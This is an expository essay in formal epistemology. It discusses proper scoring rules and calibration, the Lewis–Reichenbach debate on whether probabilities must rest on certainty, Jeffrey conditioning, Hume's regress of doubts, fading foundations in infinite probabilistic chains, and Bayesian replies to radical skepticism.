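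Williams and Pettigrew's account of calibration includes the perfect score as a special case. If someone treats all 100 answers alike, the best number for each is 0.7. If he can sort them into Omar's two groups, the best numbers are 0.9 and 0.4. If he treats each answer as its own group, the best number is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ruth, Omar and the perfect scorer are all calibrated in this sense, but they differ in how finely they can sort the answers.

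However, a perfect score doesn't show that the reporter's certainty was justified. A sincere report of 100 percent expresses psychological certainty, but the answer key doesn't record whether the reporter had any evidence. Someone who guessed all the right answers and felt sure of them would also score a perfect 0. A proper score also doesn't discourage people from being too sure. Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous, expects a perfect score for saying so with 100 percent confidence, and would learn that he was wrong only when his report was checked against the answer key.

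### Accuracy as the aim of credence

Brier wanted to grade what forecasters say, but some philosophers use the same scores to evaluate credences themselves, reported or not. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Unlike a guess, which is either right or wrong, an estimate is better the closer it is to the actual value. Before anyone turns over the top card of a shuffled deck, 1/4 is a good estimate of the truth value of "it's a spade", though it would make no sense as a guess. In traditional epistemology, people should believe truths and avoid errors, whereas for Joyce they should have credences as close as possible to the truth. By his standard, falling short of certainty isn't in itself a failure.

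Pettigrew and others have developed this idea into accuracy-first epistemology, a program for deriving the rules of rational credence from the aim of accuracy. Its central argument concerns people whose credences break the laws of probability. Suppose the colleague has a credence of 0.7 that the meeting is on Tuesday and 0.5 that it isn't, which add up to 1.2. If the meeting is on Tuesday, her squared gaps total 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34. If it isn't, they total 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the totals would be 0.32 and 0.72. She can therefore know, without checking the calendar, that the second pair is more accurate. Joyce argues that it is irrational to have credences when some alternative is sure to be more accurate. He proves that, for a large class of scores, credences avoid this defect only if they obey the laws of probability.

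The argument fails under some other measures of inaccuracy. A natural one, the absolute-value score, does demand certainty. It is the unsquared gap between credence and truth value. Someone with a credence of 0.7 who reports q then expects a score of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q. This falls as q rises, so her best report is 1. As Joyce points out, anyone who is more confident than not does best under this rule by moving to certainty. Omar's honest reports on the quiz would average 0.30, and his rounded ones 0.22.

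The rule can also favor certainty in claims that can't all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes a case with three possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Suppose someone is about to draw a red, green or blue ball. A person with a credence of 1/3 in each color has gaps that total 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person with a credence of 0 in each color has a total of only 1. The rule thus favors the person who is certain that each color won't be drawn, although one of them must be.

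Joyce has a more general argument for strictly proper scores, adapted from Allan Gibbard. If a score is improper, some people will expect other credences to be more accurate than their own. Such a person is in a position like that of someone who says "It's raining, but I don't believe it", because her own credences give her reason not to rely on them. Some of these credences are clearly reasonable, such as a credence of 5/6 that a fair die won't land on six. Joyce concludes that an acceptable score must not put people with reasonable credences in this position.

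Accuracy may not be all that matters. In *Can All-Accuracy Accounts Justify Evidential Norms?*, Meacham observes that a belief can fit the evidence and still be false, so it is unclear why someone who cares only about accuracy should care about evidence. Accuracy-first philosophers reply that following the evidence is the best way to pursue accuracy. Meacham answers that their derivations rely on rules of choice that already mention the person's evidence. Fred's case supports the doubt, because the aim of accuracy explains what is wrong with his credence if vaccines are safe, but doesn't by itself explain why he shouldn't have been so sure before anyone knew whether they were.

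### From calibration to proper scores

Williams and Pettigrew derive strictly proper scores in another way, starting from Ramsey's remark about toadstools. Their Calibration Test considers people who each give a single credence to every claim on a list, and it requires a measure of accuracy to rank highest the person whose credence equals the fraction of the claims that are true. They also assume that a person's total score is the sum of the scores of her credences, and that small changes in a credence change its score only slightly. They prove that the measures meeting these conditions are exactly those that come from continuous, strictly proper scoring rules.

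For the main step of the proof, suppose someone gives the same credence q to each of m claims, k of which are true. Her total score is k times the score of q for a truth plus (m − k) times the score of q for a falsehood. By the Calibration Test, this total is best when q = k/m. Dividing it by m gives the expected score of a person who reports q when the chance is k/m. The honest report is therefore best whenever the chance is a fraction, and continuity extends the result to all other chances. On the quiz, for example, a person who said q throughout would have an average Brier score of (q − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is also the expected score for reporting q when the chance is 0.7.

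Pettigrew had earlier made the stronger assumption that a person's inaccuracy depends partly on how far her credences are from being calibrated. Levinstein objected, in *Accuracy Uncomposed* (2017), that if calibration is valuable, accuracy should explain why, so calibration can't be part of the explanation of accuracy. This objection has less force against the Calibration Test because the test compares only people who give the same number to every claim. A calibrated person can be less accurate than an uncalibrated one, and the test doesn't imply otherwise. For example, if only one of two toadstools is wholesome, credences of 0.9 in the wholesome one and 0.2 in the other are miscalibrated, but they are far more accurate than calibrated credences of 0.5 in each.

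Part of the objection still stands, though. The absolute-value score fails the Calibration Test because, on the quiz, it ranks 100 percent confidence throughout (an average gap of 0.30) above 70 percent throughout (0.42). Its defenders, who include Patrick Maher, could reply that they never shared Ramsey's judgment. With 70 percent, Ruth misses by 0.3 on seventy answers and by 0.7 on thirty, whereas with 100 percent she would be exactly right on seventy and completely wrong on thirty. Preferring the smaller, more frequent errors seems to require some view about how bad large errors are, and that view may not follow from the idea of being close to the truth alone.

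### Does valuing accuracy rule out improper scores?

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, argue that a score can reward closeness to the truth without being proper. They consider scores that raise the gap between credence and truth to the power of 3/2 or 3 instead of squaring it. Both give the best result to someone who is certain of every truth and the worst to someone who is certain of every falsehood, and both improve whenever a credence moves closer to the truth. But neither is proper, because a person who knows that a claim has a 0.7 chance of being true does best with a bolder credence of about 0.84 under the exponent 3/2, and a more cautious one of about 0.60 under the exponent 3.

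Daoust and Côté-Bouchard compare these scores with marking exams. Every teacher wants correct answers, but one who trains doctors may subtract points for wrong answers to discourage guessing, while another may be happy to let students guess. Someone who values only accuracy could likewise allow preachers and stockbrokers to be bolder than engineers. They reply to Joyce that he treats trusting one's own credences as good in itself, so accuracy is no longer the only value. They also doubt that people's intuitions favor proper scores. Suppose three claims are all true, and one weather channel gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, while another gives them 1, 1 and 0.1. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard would rather watch the second, although its squared gaps total 0.81, more than the first channel's 0.77.

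This seems right about the bare idea of accuracy, and it weakens the claim that accuracy is the only aim of credence. It matters less for confidence reports, because a listener usually wants to find out how confident the speaker is. Even for reports, using a proper score is partly a convenience. If the colleague's employer used the exponent 3/2 and she said 84 percent, a listener who knew the rule could work out that her credence was 70 percent. A listener could also correct for a rule that made reports too cautious. But under the absolute-value score, people with credences of 51 and 99 percent would both say 100 percent, so a listener couldn't recover their credences.

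### A practical reason for proper scores

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, agrees that propriety is hard to justify by accuracy alone. He justifies it by the decisions people make with their credences.

In his example, Alice is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If she carries it, she loses 1 unit of well-being if it rains and 2 if it doesn't. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. If her credence in rain is x, her expected loss is 2 − x with the umbrella and 4x without it, so she should take it when x is above 0.4. For this decision, it matters only whether her credence is above or below 0.4, so a credence of 0.5 serves her as well as one of 0.9.

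But Alice doesn't know in advance which decisions will depend on rain. She might have to decide about a picnic or a baseball ticket, and each decision has its own cutoff. Suppose her credence in rain is x, and she gives equal weight to every possible cutoff c. If it rains, she decides wrongly wherever c is above x, and the penalty for each mistake is 1 − c on Levinstein's scale. These penalties add up to (1 − x)²/2. If it stays dry, she decides wrongly wherever c is below x, with a penalty of c each time, which adds up to x²/2. Either way, the total is half the Brier score. Mark Schervish proved that other weightings produce other proper scores, and that the score is strictly proper as long as practically every cutoff gets some weight. A weighting that emphasizes cutoffs near 0 and 1 gives the logarithmic score.

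On this account, the right score depends on what is at stake. Levinstein considers the chance that his house will burn down within a year. The difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 matters a great deal to him because it affects how much he would pay for insurance, but he hardly cares whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million. Once the chance is that low, he calls himself "effectively morally certain". This is close to Descartes's practical sense of moral certainty, and it applies near the end of the scale, where few decisions depend on the exact number.

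Daoust and Côté-Bouchard object that some accurate credences have no practical use. A man with ten seconds to live may know that he will never need to know whether the number of giant sequoias in Muir Woods is even. If he is certain of this, every cutoff gets zero weight, so there are no positive weights from which Schervish's theorem could build a score. Levinstein could insist that nobody should be that certain, but then his defense of graded confidence would depend on a controversial ban on certainty. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard also describe a patient who would be comforted by an unrealistic belief that she will survive. Levinstein sets such cases aside by assuming that people don't value having particular credences for their own sake.

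Gabrielle Kerbel's proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, avoids the problem of useless truths by replacing practical decisions with guesses. Suppose the dying man has to guess either that the number of sequoias is even or that a coin with a known bias will land heads. He gets 1 point for a true guess and none for a false one, so he should choose the sequoias if his credence in an even number is higher than the coin's chance of heads. Averaging his expected points over all possible biases gives a strictly proper score for his credence. This score is again based on the Brier score, which is halved and subtracted from an amount that doesn't depend on his credence. Someone who cares only about accuracy may still ask why such guesses should set the standard.

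Levinstein's argument applies more easily to spoken confidence than to private credence, because a speaker rarely knows what her listeners will do with the number. If the colleague is 90 percent confident but says 100, someone may buy the nonrefundable ticket that 90 percent would not have justified.

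## Must a probability rest on something certain?

A proper score rewards the colleague for reporting her actual credence, however she arrived at it. But if someone asks why she says 90 percent, she will give a reason, such as an agenda she read last week. If she is only fairly sure what the agenda said, she needs a reason for that too. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis thought that such a series must end in something she is certain of. In 1946 he wrote, "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain." If he was right, graded confidence can't replace certainty, because every credence ultimately depends on a certainty.

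### Lewis against Reichenbach

The usual rule for learning from evidence seems to support Lewis. Under this rule, conditionalization, someone who learns E changes her credence in any claim H to the credence she previously had in H given E:

new P(H) = P(H|E) = P(H and E)/P(E).

The rule also sets her credence in E itself to P(E|E), which is 1, so she can use it only for evidence she has learned with certainty. Lewis could add that doubtful grounds can't normally give a belief a probability of 1. But he wanted to show that a belief can't have even a probability of 0.5 unless something is certain.

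According to *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017), Lewis's main argument is in his book *Mind and the World Order* (1929). Lewis held that "q is probable" is short for "q is probable given A". If A was itself only probable, he multiplied the probability of q given A by the probability of A. If A was probable only given something else, he multiplied by another number below 1. With 0.9 at every step, the probability of q falls to about 0.35 after ten steps and about 0.005 after fifty. An endless series would give every claim a probability of zero. Since that is absurd, Lewis concluded that the series must end in a certainty.

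Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, argued with Lewis about this from 1930 until 1952. He suspected that people who want a certain basis for probabilities are still equating knowledge with certainty. He also found a mistake in the multiplication. Lewis had counted only the cases in which A is true, but q might be true even if A is false. The correct formula, the rule of total probability, covers both:

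P(q) = P(q|A)P(A) + P(q|¬A)P(¬A),

where ¬A means that A is false. Suppose the colleague is 80 percent confident that the agenda said Tuesday. If it did, she thinks the meeting is 95 percent likely to be on Tuesday, and if it didn't, 30 percent. Lewis's multiplication gives 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. But there is also a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 that the agenda said something else and the meeting is on Tuesday anyway, so her credence should be 0.82.

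Her credence in Tuesday is a weighted average of 0.95 and 0.3, so it has to lie between them. However long she goes on doubting the agenda, those doubts can't bring it below 0.3. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005) give the general result in *Probability without certainty*. If the probability of q is above zero both given A and given ¬A, then its overall probability is above zero. Multiplication is right only if q can't be true without A, as with a plan that fails if any one of the colleague's ten claims is false.

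Bertrand Russell independently made Lewis's mistake in a 1948 book, and admitted it when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis, however, still doubted at a 1951 symposium that an endless series could settle on any value except zero, even with the extra term, and he asked for a proof. Reichenbach died in 1953, apparently without providing one. Lewis also raised an objection that arithmetic alone can't answer. He thought Reichenbach was leaning probabilities against one another, and that "unless some of them can stand up alone, they will all fall flat."

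### Learning from a glimpse

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for learning that doesn't require certainty. Suppose the colleague walks past the meeting room in poor light and glimpses a notice on the door. Let E be the claim that the notice says Tuesday, and H the claim that the meeting is on Tuesday. Her credence in H is 0.9 given E and 0.2 given ¬E. Before the glimpse, her credence in E was 0.3, so her credence in H was 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41. The glimpse raises her credence in E to 0.7 but doesn't settle the matter. Jeffrey's rule is

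new P(H) = P(H|E) × new P(E) + P(H|¬E) × new P(¬E),

which gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69. If she had read the notice clearly, her new credence in E would have been 1, and the rule would have given 0.9, just as conditionalization does. The formula is the rule of total probability with new weights, and its second half is the term that Lewis left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science* credits Jeffrey with showing how to do what Lewis thought couldn't be done.

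Jeffrey called his wider view radical probabilism. Bradley (2005) describes it in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* as the view that people can justifiably change their beliefs without learning anything for certain, and that nobody has an ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world. On this view, the colleague's 0.7 can be a basic judgment that she doesn't derive from anything firmer.

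The rule works only if the glimpse leaves P(H|E) and P(H|¬E) unchanged, a condition called rigidity. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, gives a similar requirement for ordinary conditionalization, which is right only if the person now fully believes the evidence and the evidence is as relevant to everything else as it was before. Suppose the colleague also notices that the paper is yellow and curling. She may now think this week's meeting is only 60 percent likely to be on Tuesday even if the notice says Tuesday. Her credence in H should then be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.48. Because rigidity can fail, Bradley regards both rules as tools for good judgment rather than valid rules of inference.

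A defender of Lewis could say that the glimpse did make the colleague certain that the notice looked to her as if it said Tuesday. Suppose it had a 98 percent chance of looking that way if it said Tuesday, and an 18 percent chance if it didn't. Conditionalizing on how it looked takes her credence in E from 0.3 to 0.294/(0.294 + 0.126) = 0.7. Her credence in H then rises to 0.69, as before, provided the look of the notice bears on the meeting only through what the notice says.

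Jeffrey's rule shows that she could have changed her credences sensibly without learning anything for certain, though it doesn't prove that this is what happened. People often can't say what about a glimpse changed their credences, and hardly anyone has a prior opinion about how likely a smudge is to look just like that. A moment later, the colleague may not even be sure how the notice looked. Insisting that she must have been certain of something because her credences changed assumes what Lewis needed to prove.

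Another objection is that the order of the evidence can matter. Suppose the colleague has a credence of 0.5 that the notice says Tuesday and 0.5 that the secretary said Tuesday, and she thinks each is 80 percent likely if the other is true and 20 percent likely if it isn't. A glimpse raises her credence about the notice to 0.6, then a half-heard remark raises her credence about the secretary to 0.6. She ends up with 0.62 for the notice and 0.6 for the secretary. If she hears the remark first, the two numbers are swapped. She received different evidence in the two cases, so this need not be irrational. The glimpse had already raised her credence about the secretary to 0.56, so a remark that raised it only to 0.6 was weaker evidence than one that raised it there from 0.5. If each experience instead multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, the order makes no difference.

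Jeffrey's rule also doesn't specify how much a glimpse should change someone's probability. Another person might glimpse the same notice and jump to 0.99. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) lists this sort of worry among the main challenges to Jeffrey: if probabilities are subjective, it is hard to see how some judgments can be better than others. The essay argues that the challenge can be met. One way to compare such judgments is to score them. Someone who regularly jumps to 0.99 after a glimpse will score badly if she is right about only 70 percent of the notices. But scoring means checking her record, and she can't do that while she is standing at the door.

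### Hume's regress

David Hume thought that confidence would shrink to nothing if people followed reason strictly. His argument in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), begins with mathematics, where the rules are certain but people make mistakes in applying them. A mathematician grows more confident in a new proof each time she goes over it, and more confident still when her friends approve, so she can't have been certain at the start. How much she should trust a calculation depends on how often she has been right before.

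But her estimate of her own reliability could also be wrong, and so could her estimate of how good that estimate is. Hume claimed that each new doubt must weaken the original belief a little, and that an endless series of them would lead to "a total extinction of belief and evidence."

Suppose a mathematician adds the numbers from 1 to 1000 by hand and correctly gets 500,500. She thinks her total is 90 percent likely to be right if her view of her own reliability is sound. She thinks that view is 90 percent likely to be sound if she is a good judge of such things, and so on for each further judgment. If she multiplies these numbers, her confidence in the total falls from 0.9 to 0.81 to 0.73 and keeps falling toward zero.

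Some of Hume's critics have replied, correctly, that an endless product of numbers below 1 doesn't have to be zero. The product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, whose factors are 1 − 1/n² for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, equals 1/2. But the reply works only if the doubts shrink quickly, and Hume gives no reason to think they do.

The better reply is that multiplying the probabilities is a mistake, because the mathematician's total may be right even if she has misjudged her own reliability. She may be better at sums than she thinks, or two slips may have cancelled out. Suppose the total is 90 percent likely to be right if her view of her reliability is sound and 60 percent likely if it is unsound, and the same figures apply at every higher level. If there is a 10 percent chance that her view is unsound, her confidence in the total should be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.87. A doubt one level up lowers the probability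 that her view is sound from 0.9 to 0.87, so her confidence in the total becomes 0.9 × 0.87 + 0.6 × 0.13 = 0.861. Another doubt lowers it to 0.858, and with endless further doubts it approaches a limit of about 0.857.

Each doubt has only three tenths of the effect of the one before. Further reflection could even make her more confident. If she had started with an even chance that her view of her reliability was sound, her confidence in the total would have started at 0.75, then risen to 0.825 and 0.848, approaching the same limit. Atkinson and Peijnenburg conclude that the effect of each further doubt dwindles away, but the original probability does not.

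By zero, Hume may have meant evenly balanced evidence, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, points out that Hume often measures evidence by subtracting the unfavorable cases from the favorable ones, which gives zero when the two are equal. A probability of zero in the modern sense would make the mathematician certain that her total was wrong.

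The rule of total probability can produce this result, but only in special cases. If a rumor passes along a line of people who each have a 10 percent chance of reversing it, the probability that the listener hears the truth is 0.9 after one person, 0.82 after two and 0.756 after three, and it keeps falling toward 0.5. Millican suggests that Hume may have thought of repeated checking as like a chain of testimony. But if the mathematician misjudges her own reliability, that doesn't reverse her answer, so she has no reason to lower her confidence to even odds.

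Millican's main objection is that the reasoner has no duty to start the series of doubts at all. He imagines that he has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the solution is wrong. If his records show that he gets 95 percent of such equations right, it makes sense to pay up to $50 for insurance. If he then doubts the 95 percent figure, he should recount his records. Assessing how well he estimates his own reliability would help only if he had records of that too. If they showed that his past estimates were always three points too high, he should lower this one to 92 percent, but he would still have no reason to change his solution. After a few more levels of checking, he would have no records left and no basis for his doubts.

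This objection goes deeper than the arithmetical one because it questions whether reason requires endless self-assessment. Even if it does, the arithmetic shows that the mathematician can keep most of her confidence. Hume could find no error in his argument, so he explained the survival of belief by human nature. He said that people can no more stop judging than they can stop breathing, and that such strained reflections lose their influence after the first step or two. He may be right about the psychology, but if the multiplication is a mistake, we don't need to appeal to human nature to explain why belief survives this argument.

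### Fading foundations

Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply the proof that Lewis asked Reichenbach for. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether a bacterium has some trait. Each bacterium has a single parent, and it has the trait with probability α if its parent has it and β if its parent lacks it. The researcher doesn't know whether the parent has the trait, because that depends on the grandparent, and so on back.

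By the rule of total probability, the chance that the bacterium has the trait is β + (α − β) times the chance that its parent has it. The same formula applies to the parent, so the researcher can substitute it for the parent's chance, then do the same for the grandparent, and continue. In an endless line this gives

β + β(α − β) + β(α − β)² + ... = β/(1 − α + β).

With α = 0.99 and β = 0.04, the result is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. Lewis expected zero, and he would have been right if β were zero, because a daughter could then have the trait only if her parent had it.

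A finite chain of propositions needs a probability for its first member, but that probability matters less as the chain gets longer. Roche's review of *Fading Foundations* compares a chain of 3 with a chain of 100. Raising the first member's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the final probability from about 0.168 to about 0.890 in the chain of 3, but only from about 0.796 to about 0.801 in the chain of 100. In both chains, each step removes 5 percent of the remaining gap between the probability and 0.8, because α − β is 0.95, where α and β are the probabilities of a proposition given that the one before it is true or false.

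| Length of chain | Final probability if the start has 0.1 | Final probability if the start has 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.168 | 0.890 |
| 10 | 0.359 | 0.863 |
| 30 | 0.642 | 0.823 |
| 100 | 0.796 | 0.801 |

The name "fading foundations" fits the bottom row much better than the top ones. With these numbers, it takes about 14 steps to halve the influence of the starting point, and few people could give 14 successive reasons for thinking that a meeting is on Tuesday. The influence fades faster when α and β are closer together, as in the mathematician's case, but then each claim depends less on the one behind it, so the reasons are weaker. The 0.8 that remains at the end is something like a base rate, the share of bacteria that would have the trait in the long run, whatever the first one was like.

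The starting probability doesn't always lose its influence as a chain grows. If each claim in a chain is true exactly when the next one is, they all have the same probability, and the chain doesn't determine what it is. The influence can also survive if the links get closer and closer to this strict dependence. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, half of the starting probability carries through to the final claim however long the chain becomes. They show that such cases are exceptions, so for most chains Lewis was wrong to think that an endless series of probabilities must reduce the final claim's probability to zero.

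His other complaint, that something has to stand up by itself, is harder to dismiss. Once the starting point's influence has faded, the result depends entirely on α and β, which have to come from somewhere. Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that researchers get them from observation and experiment, for instance by counting how many daughters of bacteria with the trait have it too. They don't try to persuade a skeptic who thinks all observation might be an illusion. Roche argues that they therefore show how to get more justification out of justification one already has, but not how to get any in the first place.

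Small errors in α and β can also change the final probability a lot. Suppose the experiments show only that α is between 0.98 and 0.995 and that β is between 0.03 and 0.05. The final probability could then be anywhere from 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 to 0.05/0.055, or about 0.91. Someone who wanted a firm foundation at the far end of the chain therefore has reason to want one for the values of α and β at every link.

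Nicholas Rescher, another critic of endless chains, argued that a conditional probability is a ratio of two unconditional probabilities, so nobody can know it without first knowing those two. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that many philosophers, including Karl Popper, treat conditional probabilities as basic. They add that a person can question any conditional probability and support it with a chain of its own. This answers Rescher but not Roche, since the new chain will contain new conditional probabilities.

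Roche's point shows that a person has to start with some judgments that she doesn't derive from others. She needn't be certain of them, however, so Lewis's conclusion still doesn't follow. The colleague's 0.7 for the notice was one such starting point, and a researcher's estimate that α is about 0.99 is another. Lewis assumed that any judgment not derived from others must be certain. Jeffrey's rule shows how an uncertain judgment can serve as a starting point, though it doesn't show that anyone's uncertain judgments are good.

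### Must people be certain of their own credences?

The colleague who says 90 percent might also be unsure whether her credence is really 0.9 or closer to 0.87. Perhaps a person should say "the probability is 0.9" only if she is certain of it. Rescher argued similarly that an endless series of the form "the probability is 0.9 that the probability is 0.9 that..." would tell us effectively nothing about the original claim.

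Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that this series works like the line of bacteria. Suppose q has a probability of 0.9 if the statement about its probability is true, and 0.3 if that statement is false. If the statement itself has a probability of 0.9, then q has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.84. Allowing for doubt about the next statement lowers this to 0.804, and an endless series gives 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. So an endless series can give q a definite probability. But Atkinson and Peijnenburg only suppose the 0.3, and someone with no idea how likely q is when the statement about its probability is false could not calculate q's probability this way.

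Their calculation relies on a principle named after the philosopher David Miller, that q has a probability of 0.9 given that its probability is 0.9. Miller thought the principle led to absurdity. He argued that it should also hold if "the probability of not-q" replaces the number. Given that q and not-q are equally probable, the probability of q would then equal the probability of not-q, whatever that is. But if the two are equally probable, each has a probability of 0.5. So every claim would have a probability of 0.5.

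Brian Skyrms traced the mistake to treating "the probability of not-q" as a particular number, which the principle requires. The phrase is a description that can refer to different numbers in different circumstances. If we suppose that q and not-q are equally probable, it refers to 0.5, which needn't be the actual probability of not-q. It therefore makes sense to talk about the probability of a probability, as long as we distinguish the two levels.

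The colleague could be uncertain in two ways. First, she may be unsure how strongly her evidence supports Tuesday. If she thinks there is a 75 percent chance that it supports a probability of 0.9 and a 25 percent chance that it supports 0.8, she can average them and report 0.875 without being certain which figure is correct.

The average leaves out information that matters when she learns more. Suppose she has one coin that she knows is fair and another that she knows has either two heads or two tails, but she doesn't know which. Before the first toss, she should give each coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads. If both land heads, she should stay at 50 percent for the fair coin's next toss and go to 100 percent for the other's. Her initial reports of 50 percent were both reasonable, but they don't show this difference between the coins.

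She may instead be unsure what her credence is. De Finetti, who interpreted credences as betting prices, allowed that it is a matter of fact whether someone holds a given opinion. If so, people can be mistaken or unsure about their own opinions. The colleague might hesitate over whether 87 or 90 cents is her fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the meeting is on Tuesday. To report her credence accurately, she needs to have roughly the credence she states, but she doesn't need to be certain that she has it. Similarly, a person can truthfully say what she wants for dinner without being certain that she has judged her appetite correctly.

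A small mistake about her own credence also makes little difference to her expected score. Under the Brier score, it raises her expected penalty by the square of the gap between her report and her credence, so reporting 0.9 with a credence of 0.87 adds 0.0009. If she always rounds to the nearest 10 percent, the gap is never more than 0.05, and the added penalty is never more than 0.0025.

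## Can calibration answer a skeptic who says everything might be a deception?

Small mistakes about her own credence barely lower the colleague's score, but a scorer can work that out only with an answer key. A skeptic may say that the key is part of a deception, along with the agenda, the calendar and the other people at the meeting. Unger attacked certainty, whereas this skeptic asks what entitles the colleague to think deception is even unlikely.

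### Why experience can't move the odds

Let N be the hypothesis that the world is roughly as it appears, and D the hypothesis that a deceiver is producing exactly the experiences N would produce. For any experience E, Bayes's theorem gives

P(N|E)/P(D|E) = P(E|N)/P(E|D) × P(N)/P(D).

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better N predicts the experience than D does. The skeptic has designed D to predict the same experiences as N, so the ratio is 1 and no experience changes the odds. Philosophers call this the underdetermination argument, because experience doesn't determine which hypothesis is true.

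Suppose the colleague starts with a credence of 1 in 1,000 in D and gives the rest to N, so her odds are 999 to 1 in favor of the ordinary world. After forty years of normal experience they are still 999 to 1, because a perfect deception would produce the same experience. She could nearly rule out a careless deceiver, though. If the illusion had a 1 percent chance of a visible glitch each day, the probability of 1,000 days without one would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. After 1,000 such days, her odds against the careless deceiver would rise from 999 to 1 to about 23 million to 1.

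The colleague therefore can't give more than 99.9 percent confidence to any claim that is false whenever D is true, even if she is sitting in the meeting on Tuesday. Lower credences barely change. If she would give the meeting 90 percent in an ordinary world and zero in a deceptive one, her overall credence is 0.999 × 0.9, or 89.91 percent. She has accounted for the skeptic's possibility without refuting it. In *Formal Epistemology and Cartesian Skepticism* (2018), Tomoji Shogenji observes that we don't immediately have to surrender to skepticism if we can't rule out such a hypothesis with absolute certainty.

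Some philosophers think experience can justify more than the formula allows. According to James Pryor's dogmatism, which Moretti defends in *In defence of dogmatism*, when something looks like a hand to a person, she has some immediate justification for believing that it is one, without first needing a reason to think she isn't being deceived. She can then infer that it isn't a fake hand.

Roger White objects to dogmatism because seeming to see a hand makes a fake hand more probable. Suppose that before looking, someone assigns a probability of 50 percent to a hand, 1 percent to a perfect plastic replica and 49 percent to nothing handlike. If she then seems to see a hand, her credence in a hand should rise to 50/51, about 98 percent, and her credence in a replica to 1/51, nearly 2 percent. The experience has almost doubled the probability of a fake, so it can hardly be her reason for rejecting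 one. Moretti answers that White treats having an experience as equivalent to learning that one has had it, which dogmatists needn't accept. But Moretti also thinks that if people can set priors by virtues such as simplicity, dogmatism is probably no longer an effective reply to the skeptic.

Others hold that a person who really sees an apple has better evidence than a deceived person, because her evidence includes the apple itself. The likelihood ratio would then not be 1. Schwarz, in *Evidential externalism as an antidote to skepticism?*, tests this view with an example. He rolls two dice and puts a wax apple on his desk if both land six, and otherwise a real apple that looks the same. The dice land three and four. If the evidence of a visitor who knows this setup included the real apple, she could tell by looking that the dice hadn't both landed six. She can't, and should still give the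 wax apple a 1 in 36 chance. This seems a good reason to leave the likelihood ratio at 1 and look at the priors instead.

### Who fixes the prior?

Nothing in the formula supports the figure of 1 in 1,000. In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2017) defends a probability of about 1 percent for all radically skeptical scenarios combined, including dreams and simulations, and argues that this can affect how one should act. That puts the ceiling at 99 percent. A person who starts at 50 percent will stay there, and if she reasons like the colleague, she can give the meeting only 45 percent.

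Schwarz answers that deceptive scenarios deserve a low probability before any evidence comes in. He defends this assumption, which can look like cheating, by arguing that everyone who learns from experience has a similar bias. Someone who has seen 112 ravens, all black, expects the next one to be black. Her evidence is also compatible with the next one being white, so she must have started with more credence in the possibilities where the run of black ravens continues than in those where it ends.

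If that is right, a person who refuses any such bias gives up induction as well as belief in the external world. But a bias toward regularity doesn't by itself count against D. A perfect deceiver would keep showing her black ravens, so she could confidently expect another one and still give deception even odds. To give deception lower odds, she needs a further bias, and Schwarz's example doesn't show how strong it should be.

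Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, tries to derive a low probability for one kind of deception, in which scientists keep a brain in a vat and feed it experiences by computer. Like Schwarz, he isn't trying to show that the probability is zero. He argues that the bare idea of a brain in a vat predicts almost nothing about what the brain will experience. A screen that gives every pixel a random color will almost always show static, and most of the experiences a computer could produce would be just as meaningless. If the scientists choose the experiences, they might want to produce pleasure, art, or the sensation of purple. Few of their possible purposes would lead them to simulate an ordinary life, and few scientists would have the skill to do it without bugs.

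The skeptic can add that these scientists want to simulate an ordinary life and are very good at it. Huemer replies that this addition lowers the vat story's prior probability by as much as it improves the story's prediction. Suppose someone initially finds the vat and the ordinary world equally likely, and gives orderly experience a 1 in 1,000 chance in the vat and a 1 in 2 chance in the ordinary world. Orderly experience then favors the ordinary world by 500 to 1. If the skeptic makes orderly experience part of the vat story, the story predicts it perfectly, but its prior falls to 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005. The prior of an ordinary world with orderly experience is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the odds are still 500 to 1.

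This is a fair answer to a skeptic who thinks that a hypothesis can be made to predict perfectly without becoming less probable. But the 1 in 1,000 figure rests on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them, and Huemer acknowledges that the result depends on how one divides them up. If a driver covers 100 miles in between one and two hours, the chance that she took at most an hour and a half is 1/2 if all durations are equally likely, but 2/3 if all speeds are. Huemer prefers 2/3, since her speed explains how long she took. It is much harder to say which division is right for the aims of unknown scientists. Beings who could run a perfect simulation might, for example, find ordinary lives fascinating.

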